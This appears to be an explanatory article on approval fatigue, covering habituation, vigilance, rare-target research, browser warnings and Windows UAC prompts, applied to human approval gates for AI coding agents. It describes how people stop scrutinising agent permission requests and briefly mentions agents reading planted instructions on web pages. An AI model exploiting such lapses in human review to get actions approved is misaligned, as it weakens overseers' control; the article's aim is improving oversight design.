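# Approval fatigue and habituation from frequent confirmation requests

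## Why people stop reading requests they see often

Approval fatigue is a decline in scrutiny among people who must approve many requests. It occurs in computer users who click past security warnings and in nurses who hear alarms all day. It has also become a practical problem for people who work with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files on someone's behalf. Many agents issue confirmation requests, messages that halt the system until a person approves or refuses a proposed action. In coding tools, these are usually called permission prompts. An approval gate is the rule that certain actions may not run until a person has approved them. The gate's protection depends on how well the person judges each request, and people tend to judge requests less carefully when they are frequent.

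Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Suppose that by mid-afternoon a programmer working under that default has approved thirty-nine requests to list folders, run tests and change lines of code, and none has caused harm. The fortieth request is to run "python3 setup.py", a common command that starts a setup script, and the programmer approves it in under a second. The request doesn't show what is in the script, so the programmer has approved code without seeing it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a paper on how agents damage files, uses this command as its example of a prompt that looks routine but is opaque. Forty requests would be a light day for some users, who get hundreds per session according to the paper.

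A programmer may approve a request without reading it for any of five reasons. The prompt may be so familiar that the programmer no longer notices it, the programmer may be tired, or dangerous requests may have been so rare that the programmer no longer expects them. The other two reasons are easier to defend, since reading may take more time than it saves and the agent may have earned some trust. All five lead to the same quick approval, but they call for different remedies.

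### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. *Characteristics of Habituation*, a Florida State University course handout, summarizes the nine characteristics that the psychologists Thompson and Spencer listed in *Psychological Review* in 1966. The response usually falls as a negative exponential function of the number of presentations, so most of the loss comes early. If each showing removed a tenth of the remaining attention (an invented rate), about a third would be left after ten showings and less than 2% after forty.

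Several other entries on the list yield predictions about confirmation requests. Attention should decline faster when requests come in quick succession than when they are spread over a week. It should also decline faster when requests are faint, since weak stimuli produce faster habituation than strong ones. Attention should recover when the requests stop for a while, but decline faster with each new round. Rankin and colleagues, who revised the list in 2009, added that some of the decline can last for hours, days or weeks, so a night's sleep may not fully restore attention to a prompt.

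Generalisation is the most troubling feature of habituation for safety. A habituated response to one stimulus spreads to others that resemble it, and a request to delete a database usually appears in the same box with the same buttons as a request to list a folder. The indifference people develop towards harmless requests then carries over to dangerous ones. A strong and different stimulus can restore the response, an effect called dishabituation, which is the reason to change how a warning looks. But dishabituation also weakens with repetition, so a new design, such as a red prompt, will eventually need to be replaced.

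Thompson and Spencer described habituation in simple responses to simple stimuli, and judging a shell command is more complex. Habituation is probably most useful for explaining whether people look at the text at all, before they judge it. Brain-imaging studies of people who repeatedly see the same security warning are consistent with this. Habituation explains less about why someone who does read the command still misjudges it.

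### Tiredness and the vigilance decrement

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white circle, one step each second. They had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened twelve times in twenty minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some people watched for an hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

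Detection dropped after the first thirty minutes and stayed low. The people who took the break recovered fully. Later laboratory studies found declines of varying size. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three curves from watches of 80 to 120 minutes. In one, detection fell from about 85% of targets to about 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a thirty-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

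It is less clear whether urging people to pay attention helps. In one of Mackworth's conditions, participants also waited for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Their performance then rose sharply. Shalev calls the message motivating, whereas *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption and says that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Another of Mackworth's conditions supports the second interpretation, because participants told to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone did no better. A memo telling employees to read prompts carefully is therefore unlikely to do much about approval fatigue.

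Researchers also disagree about what declines. Since the early 1960s they have used signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity is the observer's ability to tell a target from a non-target, measured as the distance between the two distributions of evidence divided by their standard deviation. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer demands before reporting a target. A tired person might see less well, or might see as well as ever but grow reluctant to report. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a shift in criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, and the dispute is still not fully settled. Jerison and Pickett suggested that same year that observers may stop looking for stretches of time, which is hard to tell apart in the data from a mixture of the other two.

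That third possibility fits the programmer best. Someone watching a clock can miss the moment when something happens, but a confirmation request stops the work and waits, so the programmer notices the request and misses only its content. The laboratory results therefore apply only partly. They do suggest an easy test. If tiredness is the cause, scrutiny should fall with time at the task and recover after a pause, whatever the prompt looks like.

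### Rare danger

Baggage screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in both cancer screening and airport checks. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that rarity itself makes people miss more targets, and psychologists now call this the low-prevalence effect. In experiments of this type, observers search a series of cluttered images and answer "present" or "absent" to each. When the experimenter makes targets rare, miss rates climb from around 10% to 30 or 40%, though the targets are no harder to see.

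The evidence on the mechanism of the low-prevalence effect is much more settled than for vigilance. Observers shift their criterion for calling an item a target, while their sensitivity mostly stays the same. In the leading account, proposed by Wolfe and Van Wert, they come to demand more evidence before calling an item a target and may also stop searching sooner. False alarms usually fall as misses rise, as one would expect if people have learned that "absent" is nearly always the right answer. Experience offers little protection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

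Feedback is an important condition for the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which observers who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to report a target, while observers without feedback shifted less or not at all. Song and Wolfe, for instance, found the effect in a road-hazard task only when they gave feedback, and *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports the same contrast in visual search. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead start to count borderline cases as targets.

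Someone who approves an agent's commands gets feedback of a sort. When the command runs and the tests pass, the approval seems to have been correct. Harm that surfaces a week later, or never surfaces, does not change that impression. If this counts as feedback in the laboratory sense, which is only an inference, approvers work under the conditions that produce the strongest effect.

Some of the misses may be motor errors. People who press "absent" hundreds of times in a row get ready to press it again, and they catch some of their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last answer. Forcing a delay before the answer can also reduce the shift. Mixing in short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback has worked too, and observers then stay more willing to report a target when it becomes rare again. All of these change what people expect or how fast they answer. The low-prevalence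 account gives no reason to think that a differently coloured prompt would do the same.

The effects of rarity and wandering attention are hard to separate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, tracked when their minds wandered, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to those moments. On this explanation, approvers who never see a dangerous request get bored, and boredom makes them miss one when it appears. This is hard to reconcile with the account based on a deliberate threshold, since people whose minds have wandered are not weighing evidence against a threshold.

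### When reading costs more than it saves

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thought that people often have a good reason for leaving a request unread, and that it isn't always a lapse caused by habituation, tiredness or rarity. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are making a sound economic decision, because following the advice takes everyone effort every day, while the attack harms only a few people.

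If an attack does harm H to each victim, and following a piece of advice lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, the advice is worth following only if the effort it takes in a year is smaller than the benefit, Δp × H. In Herley's example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

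Herley put American losses to phishing (money taken through fake websites and messages) at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of the time, three minutes of a user's attention a year was worth more than that. He also found no evidence that a certificate error, the browser's warning that it cannot confirm a site's identity, had ever saved a user from harm, and he concluded that practically all of these warnings were false alarms. Users who had seen dozens of them had correctly learned to expect a false alarm.

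He also explained why requests multiply. Whoever adds a warning ignores the value of the user's attention, though he valued one hour from every American user at a combined $2.6 billion, using twice the minimum wage. Each warning may be defensible alone, but together they exhaust the attention they all depend on.

Herley's inequality, written for passwords and web addresses, also applies to confirmation requests if it includes the chance that reading will reveal the danger. Suppose a careful reading takes 20 seconds, one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a careful reader always spots it. The reader then spends 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, for every danger caught. If the usual damage is four hours of lost work, reading takes more time than it saves. If it is the loss of a customer database that takes 500 hours to rebuild, reading saves about ninety times as much time as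 it takes. When the prompt is uninformative, as with "python3 setup.py", the reader has to open the script or guess, so checking takes more time and is less likely to catch a danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counted uninformative approvals among the contributing causes in 31 of the 290 reports it examined.

Herley's argument is weakest in its use of average harm. Averages suit phishing, where losses are many and moderate and banks refund most of them. They suit an agent with access to irreplaceable data much less well, because a single bad approval can outweigh the time saved over years. An employee who skips the reading also keeps the time saved while the employer bears the loss, so the choice can be rational for the employee and bad for everybody else. Finally, Herley shows only that users' behaviour is consistent with weighing time against harm, and habituated users who never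 weighed anything would behave the same way.

### Trust that the source has earned

Someone who has watched an agent make hundreds of sensible requests has evidence that the next one will be sensible too. Reading it less closely may be ordinary learning, like trusting a colleague who is usually right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for events that have not yet happened, puts the chance of a harmful request after n harmless ones at 1/(n + 2). That is about 2.4% after forty requests and about 0.1% after a thousand. A year's record therefore supports quite a lot of trust, but a day's record supports far less than people are likely to feel by the end of the day.

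A run of good outcomes is evidence only if the approver would have noticed a bad one. Someone who stopped reading after the twentieth request has twenty observations and is assuming that the later requests were fine too. The record also covers only circumstances like those that produced it, so it provides little evidence about a new kind of task, or about an agent that has just read a web page where an attacker planted instructions.

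There is little evidence on whether trust explains the behaviour of people who work with coding agents, and it is mixed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers and also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved their attention from single requests to the course of the work. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, software practitioners described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The paper warns against taking repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. Trust can also be misplaced. In an experiment that *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe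 their code was secure.

Trust should be distinguishable from habituation. Trust is specific to one source and one kind of action, so it should collapse after a bad surprise and should not extend to a new agent that uses the same dialogue box, whereas habituation would extend to the new agent.

### Why the cause matters

A tired approver needs a break or a shorter shift, and a habituated one may read again for a while if the request looks different. Neither measure helps when someone has correctly concluded that reading the requests is a waste of time. That person sees the redesigned prompt, learns that it is also about something harmless, such as listing a folder, and goes on as before. Making the requests worth reading would change this behaviour. That could mean asking about fewer harmless actions, writing text that makes the danger quick to see, or asking only when the possible loss is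 large. The same changes would suit someone whose trust in the agent is justified, since a request from a reliable agent deserves attention mainly when the agent's record does not cover the action.

It is hard to tell from outside which cause is at work. Rest can restore attention whether people are tired or habituated, so an improvement after lunch does little to distinguish the two. One test would be to give people a break from the prompts but keep them on demanding work. If their attention recovered, that would suggest habituation, whereas continued inattention would suggest tiredness. Raising the stakes of some requests, and telling people so, would identify those who ignore requests because they have calculated that reading them isn't worth the effort. In most workplaces, several causes will be present at once, and some remedies for one can worsen another. Planting dangerous-looking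 requests should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but each one takes up time, which by Herley's reasoning is already scarce.

### Approval rate and catch rate

The approval rate, the share of all requests that people approve, is usually easy to calculate from logs of confirmation requests. Anthropic has put it at 93% for Claude Code. This figure doesn't prove that people are rubber-stamping requests, or approving them without judging them. Protection is measured by the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses.

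Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. Three reviewers each refuse 30.

| Reviewer | Refuses, of 10 dangerous | Refuses, of 990 harmless | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, errs on the safe side | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% | 3% on average |
| Refuses only what looks unfamiliar, and guesses wrong | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

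The random reviewer has roughly a 74% chance of letting all ten dangerous requests through. Someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell this reviewer from the careful one.

When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of how many of them a reviewer catches. If a share d of requests is dangerous, and the reviewer catches a share c of those and refuses a share f of the harmless ones, the approval rate is 1 − dc − (1 − d)f. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who refuses only those ten approves 99%, and one who refuses nothing approves 100%, so a few refusals of harmless requests can hide the difference entirely. Only an approval rate above 99% limits how many of the dangerous requests the reviewer could have caught. At 99.5%, the reviewer has refused five requests and so caught at most half of the dangerous ones.

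The approval rate rises when people stop reading requests, but it also rises when the agent becomes safer, because fewer of its requests deserve refusal. An increase from 95% to 98% could have either cause, and approval logs alone don't show which. Measuring the share of dangerous requests that people catch requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and the surest way to know is to plant them.

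## Browser security warnings

When a browser detects a problem with a website, it often shows a full-page warning, and the user can turn back or click through to the site. These warnings are among the most thoroughly studied confirmation requests. Researchers have observed how people respond to them in laboratories and brain scanners, and have recorded the choices of millions of ordinary users.

Most of the research concerns certificate warnings, which older papers call SSL warnings. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the site sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, that the name matches the address, and that the certificate has not expired. A failed check may mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection and impersonating the site. Far more often, an administrator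 has forgotten to renew the certificate or misconfigured the server. The browser usually can't distinguish these cases, so it leaves the decision to the user, who has even less information.

Most certificate warnings were false alarms, as Herley had argued. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false warning because they were misconfigured. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) puts the number of false warnings at hundreds of millions a month.

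Malware and phishing warnings look much like certificate warnings but are nearly always correct. The browser shows them when an address is on Google's Safe Browsing list of malicious sites, which has a negligible rate of false alarms. Clicking through a malware warning is therefore almost certainly a real risk, unlike clicking through a certificate warning, which is usually the right decision. If people ignored warnings indiscriminately, they would treat both kinds alike.

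### Laboratory results and real decisions

Early experiments suggested that people ignored most security warnings. For *Crying Wolf* (2009), Sunshine and colleagues surveyed 409 people about certificate warnings, and fewer than half said they would continue to the site. The researchers then gave 100 people tasks that triggered these warnings. On a bank's website, 90% clicked through in Firefox 2 and in Internet Explorer 7, but only 55% did in Firefox 3, which had a new warning design. On a university library's website, where a mistake would matter less, 95% clicked through in Firefox 2, 100% in Internet Explorer 7 and 60% in Firefox 3. Click-through rates were 35 to 40 percentage points lower with the new design, and 5 to 10 points lower on the bank's website than on the library's.

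The laboratory setting probably raised these click-through rates. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative sample and also found high rates, 80% in Firefox 3.5 and 72% in Internet Explorer 7. But 46% of their participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. An earlier study by Schechter and colleagues also suggests that experimental conditions raise the rate. Among participants who logged in to a bank with their own passwords, 36% clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were role-playing with fake passwords.

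Akhawe and Felt studied warnings outside the laboratory by using telemetry, the usage data that some people let their browsers send to the manufacturer. They collected data on 25.4 million Chrome and Firefox warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, and calculated how often users clicked through.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
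| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Clicking through a warning is a form of approval, so these clickthrough rates are approval rates. Almost all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so their rates also give a good estimate of the catch rate, the share of dangerous sites that users turned back from. That share was between 77% and 93%, which is respectable for a message that keeps people from something they want. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that users ignore every warning.

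The certificate figures are much weaker evidence of how well warnings protect users. Akhawe and Felt could not identify the false alarms in their data, so a click-through rate of 70% does not show how many real attacks users avoided.

Users also seem to have doubted malware warnings when they had reason to. Chrome's click-through rate for malware warnings varied between 11.2% and 24.9% from week to week, while Firefox's barely changed. Chrome showed a full-page warning even when a reputable site had loaded an item, such as an advertisement, from a listed address, whereas Firefox silently blocked the item. Akhawe and Felt suspect that Chrome users who knew and trusted the site did not believe the warning.

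### Why Chrome users clicked through more often

In the study, users clicked through 33% of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, a gap that is hard to interpret. The Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings, compared with 16.7 million for Chrome, and from people testing a pre-release version. Testing a pre-release version probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chrome's own pre-release testers clicked through at least as often as its ordinary users.

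Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that the extra clicks mattered much. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users still clicked through more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. People seem to decide once and then make however many clicks the browser requires. A second confirmation is therefore unlikely to add much protection, although the study did not test extra clicks experimentally.

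Chrome blocked access completely when certificates failed on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, so the warnings its users could click through concerned less sensitive sites on average. This could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox's warning also looked more alarming, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title.

The browsers' handling of past decisions may also have affected the clickthrough rates. By default, Firefox remembered a decision to proceed and did not warn again about the same certificate, while Chrome warned on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who meets two faulty sites, leaves the first and visits the second nine times. In Firefox, that user sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the user sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%. The user behaves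 the same way in both browsers, but Chrome's rate is higher because it includes eight repeat warnings. Those repeats might also have taught Chrome users to pay less attention, but the logs don't show how much each effect contributed.

Some of the evidence does suggest fatigue. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an untrusted issuer, caused 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of them. Expired certificates caused 17.6%, and users clicked through 57.4% of those. About half of the click-throughs came within 1.7 seconds for untrusted issuers, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt took this as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also offered a more charitable explanation. A site with an untrusted issuer triggers the same warning on every visit, so regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises people who have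 recently used the site without a warning.

The number of warnings per person also suggests that experience of false alarms is a likelier explanation than sheer repetition for why users click through. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's 16.7 million certificate warnings, which went to about 4.5 million installed browsers, an average of fewer than four each over roughly five weeks. Some people will have seen many more, but that average is very low compared with the hundreds of requests that some coding agents' users get in a session.

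Users still showed some thought when they proceeded. In Firefox's last dialogue box, they unticked the option to store the exception permanently 21.3% of the time and backed out 14.6% of the time. Hardly anyone looked for further information, however. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details", so the first screen has to include anything a person needs for the decision.

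Technical skill did not reliably make people more careful. Linux users clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, against 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technically skilled people may be more confident or more curious. If so, programmers who supervise coding agents may be less cautious than the general public.

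### Measuring habituation directly

Logs record what people clicked but not whether they looked at the warning. A research group centred on Brigham Young University (BYU) has tried to measure attention directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track brain activity while people looked at warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second showing and fell further with each later one.

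A single session can't show whether attention recovers afterwards, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each. These included 40 warnings that each appeared four times a day. Twenty always looked the same, while the other twenty, called polymorphic warnings, changed each time, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation or a zoom. The remaining images showed ordinary software, including some that were new each day, so that the researchers could distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

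Eye fixations, the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail, fell from an average of 9.1 per image on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a session, fixations on a warning fell by about 0.25 with each showing. Overnight they recovered by an average of 0.37, roughly half the drop over four showings. The brain scans also showed recovery on the second, third and fourth days, but no significant recovery on the fifth.

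Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but did not stop it. Based on the published coefficients, fixations on polymorphic warnings fell about a third more slowly within a session than fixations on unchanging ones, and about a fifth more slowly over the week. The researchers also expected attention to polymorphic warnings to recover better overnight, but neither the scans nor the eye tracking showed this.

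The experiment was very unlike ordinary computer use because people lay in a scanner, rated how severe each warning was, and risked nothing by ignoring the warnings. A second experiment in the same paper addressed this limitation by following people for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones. They saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day, and the researchers recorded whether they heeded them.

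Vance and colleagues report that adherence dropped substantially even at that rate. Among people who got polymorphic warnings, it dropped much more slowly and was still high at the end of the three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business, in *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), summarized the benefit as 20 percent more attention and adherence. The study is the best evidence that habituation changes decisions as well as eye movements, and that a handful of requests a day can be enough to cause it. But three weeks is short compared with the life of a piece of software, and habituation theory predicts that people will eventually tire of the variations too.

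### When routine notices wear down attention to serious ones

If habituation spreads from routine notices to serious warnings that resemble them, people could tune out a serious warning the first time they see it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this with 600 people recruited online.

The participants used their own computers and believed that the experiment was loading real external websites. They classified pictures of Batman as animated or photographic, and after each picture they had to click "continue" on a small notice that reported their score. Half of them got a different message after the first picture, before they had seen any score notices. The other half got it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed fourteen notices. For most participants, the message was one of four imitations of Firefox messages. Two of these, a request for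 the user's location and a request to install an add-on, looked much like the score notice. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs embedded in a document), looked quite different.

Fourteen harmless notices were enough to change people's behavior. The paper reports odds, which are converted below to the shares of people who clicked through.

| Message | Before any score notices | After 14 score notices |
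|---|---|---|
| Location request (similar) | 25% | 46% |
| Add-on request (similar) | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program (different) | 3% | 3% |
| Open a macro file (different) | 13% | 8% |

To check for tiredness, the researchers showed the remaining participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning. These participants responded as quickly after fifteen pictures as after one, while responses to the location request became more than a second faster. General fatigue therefore does not explain the result.

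The evidence that similarity was responsible is weaker. The four messages differed in content as well as appearance. So few people agreed to save a program that a change would have been hard to detect. The result for the add-on request was only just significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The paper also treats the response time for the program message as unchanged, although its analysis gives a p-value of 0.021 for a decline. The researchers acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

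Later work by the same group supports the main finding. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) reported two field experiments and one fMRI experiment in a longer paper with the same main title, *Fog of Warnings*. They found that habituation spread less when a warning looked different from routine notices or required a different response. A replication by an independent group would be more convincing, since almost all the direct measurements of habituation to warnings described here come from this group.

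Software companies usually want every dialogue box to look and work the same, so that programs are easier to learn. These experiments suggest that people more easily ignore a serious request when it looks and works like a routine one.

### Forcing people to look

A designer can also require users to attend to the important part of a warning before they can answer it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested a range of design features they called attractors. Some only highlighted key information, such as the name of a program's publisher, while others temporarily blocked the risky option to draw the user's attention to that information.

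*Tuning Out Security Warnings* reviews earlier studies, including a habituation test in which participants answered the same dialogue box repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% of users noticed the change immediately. Attractors that held users back made them two to three times as likely to take the new information into account, but many still missed it because the starting rate was so low.

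In a follow-up study, *Harder to Ignore?*, the same team showed people the box at four levels of frequency (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014). The proportion who immediately noticed the change fell to a third as exposure increased. This result is directly relevant to approval gates because the researchers set the frequency themselves. Logs like Chrome's can show only that common warnings get less attention, which might be because common warnings are usually harmless.

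Neither experiment shows how long the benefit of forced attention lasts. Each took place in a single online session, so the attractors had only minutes to lose their effect. After a month of typing a word before every approval, someone might still read the request, or might have learned to type the word without reading. The phone experiment is somewhat encouraging because its changing designs included animation, but its warnings never blocked an answer. Forced attention also takes time on every harmless request, and Herley's argument implies that people who find the delay seldom helps have a reason to look for a way around it.

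### What users say about their decisions

Habituation may not explain every ignored warning, but some users do cite it as their reason. In a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and more than half of those said they did so because they saw warnings every day.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users why they had heeded or ignored a real warning they had just seen. Users gave many reasons, which depended on the situation. The researchers found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from making good decisions. They concluded that further progress would have to come from clearing up many smaller misunderstandings.

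The surveys and experiments conflict less than they seem to. Surveys tend to understate habituation because people are poor at noticing their own inattention, and someone who clicked through a warning in a second and a half may later give a sensible reason that played no part at the time. The experiments show that repetition can reduce attention, but most of them used far more repetition than browser users normally encounter. Browsers had also improved their warnings by 2018. Habituation is probably one of several reasons people click through certificate warnings at their ordinary frequency. That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to a system that asks for approval hundreds of times a day, where conditions are closer to those of the experiments.

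### What browser makers changed

In *Improving SSL warnings*, a talk on Chrome's certificate warnings, Felt set out three goals. Browsers should warn only when someone is under attack, users should understand the warnings, and users should follow the advice. Google pursued the last two goals with a new Chrome warning, field-tested and described in 2015, that used simpler text and made the safe choice the prominent one. The share of users who followed the advice and turned back rose by almost 30 percentage points, but tests showed that users didn't understand the threat much better. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) describes a similar overhaul of Firefox's most common certificate warnings, which drew on outside studies and the company's own research.

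A warning that persuades people without informing them works well as long as they lose little by heeding it, which is usually true of leaving a website. But when nearly all warnings are false alarms, a more persuasive design also turns more people away from harmless sites, and each of those decisions counts as a success in the adherence figures.

Chrome also stopped asking the same question on every visit. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, noted that eight major browsers had four different policies on how long to remember a user's decision to proceed past a warning. Repeating a warning the user believes is false undermines trust in the browser and adds no security, but remembering the decision forever makes a single mistake permanent. The paper compared six policies in a months-long field experiment, and Chrome adopted its recommendation to remember the decision for a week.

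Felt's first goal required finding out where the false alarms came from. The causes included computers with the wrong date, antivirus software, filters installed by schools and employers, and captive portals, the login pages that hotels and airports put in front of their wireless networks. Felt had thought they were mostly mistakes by website owners. Acer and colleagues then studied a sample of more than 300 million certificate errors. They reviewed over 2,000 reports by hand and used them to write rules that could diagnose about two-thirds of reports automatically. More than half of the errors came from the user's device or network.

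Many of these problems have a fix that a general security warning would not suggest. For example, a laptop whose clock is two years behind will reject valid certificates on many sites, and its owner will soon learn to click through the warnings. Chrome now tries to detect the wrong date and asks the user to correct the clock.

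## Windows administrator prompts and push sign-in approvals

Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC), a feature that asked the user for permission before letting a program change the system. UAC became one of the most disliked parts of Vista. It is a useful case because Microsoft counted the prompts, published some of the figures, and then cut the number of prompts in Windows 7.

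### What triggered a prompt

Most home users of earlier versions of Windows worked in an administrator account, so any program they ran could change anything on the computer. Microsoft's Ben Fathi reported in *User Account Control* that even in 2008, 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights.

When administrators signed in, Vista gave them two security tokens, which are records of what a program may do. Programs normally ran with the weaker token. If a program needed the stronger one, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Vista dimmed the screen and asked the user to approve. Microsoft calls this step elevation. Standard users had to enter an administrator's password instead of clicking a button. Other programs could not draw on the dimmed screen, so malware could not fake the prompt or cover part of it.

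### Putting pressure on software makers

Microsoft also aimed the prompts at software companies. Many programs required administrator rights they did not need, often because they stored their settings in a part of Windows reserved for the system. Their makers had little reason to fix this while nearly every customer was an administrator. David Cross, who had helped develop UAC, told a security conference in 2008 that its purpose was "to annoy users", according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). Microsoft wanted people to stop working as administrators and software makers to stop requiring them to.

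Herley complained that designers ignore how much of users' attention they take up, but Microsoft took it up deliberately, to make badly written programs unpleasant to use.

The plan seems to have worked on software makers. Fathi reported that 775,312 different programs and tasks produced prompts in Vista's first months, but 168,149 did by August 2008, a fall of 78%. The share of sessions (from logon to logoff, or 24 hours at most) with at least one prompt fell from 50% to 33%. Better software contributed to the decline, but so did the fact that people install fewer programs and change fewer settings once they have had a computer for a while.

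Microsoft was slower than other companies to fix its own software. Windows produced about 40% of all prompts. Its components caused 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 of the top 50 after the first service pack, partly because other companies had fixed their programs. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich, in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, conceded that the prompts did nothing to encourage Microsoft to make Windows work better for standard users.

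### Whether users read the prompts

Users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the first service pack. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit. A few months earlier, Cross had put the share of cancelled prompts at 7% and taken it as a sign that people were paying attention, Digital Trends reported. Neither conclusion follows from an approval rate alone, especially as most prompts concerned something the user had just tried to do.

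In a laboratory study at Microsoft, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. The figure was 83% when Microsoft tested new designs for Windows 7 that showed where a file came from and highlighted verified publishers. Fathi did not say how many people took part in either test, but the improvement is large and suggests that much of the problem lay in the text of the prompts. However, someone can know why a prompt has appeared and still be wrong about whether the program is safe.

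Some people turned UAC off, the same decision that users of coding agents make when they switch to a bypass mode. Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) used data from nine million sessions in late 2007 to dispute a claim in the magazine *Maximum PC* that most users turned it off almost at once. UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. CRN reported the remaining 12% as a share of users, but it is a share of sessions and doesn't show how many people had turned UAC off. Fathi admitted that the setting was hard to find, so some people may have left UAC on only because they couldn't find the switch.

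In *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?*, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) examined UAC independently of Microsoft through a user study and interviews. All 45 participants used an administrator account. By the researchers' criteria, 69% did not use UAC correctly, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of an account with fewer rights or the risks of one with more. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but the results suggest a cause of bad approvals that has little to do with repetition. People who don't know what administrator rights are have no basis for granting or refusing them, even if prompts are rare and they read each one carefully.

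### How Windows 7 reduced the prompts

Windows 7, released in 2009, stopped asking about most changes that users made through Windows' own tools. Vista had in effect offered a choice between all prompts and none. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes the four settings that replaced it:

- a prompt for every system change, as in Vista
- a prompt only when a program from outside Windows asked for administrator rights, which was the default
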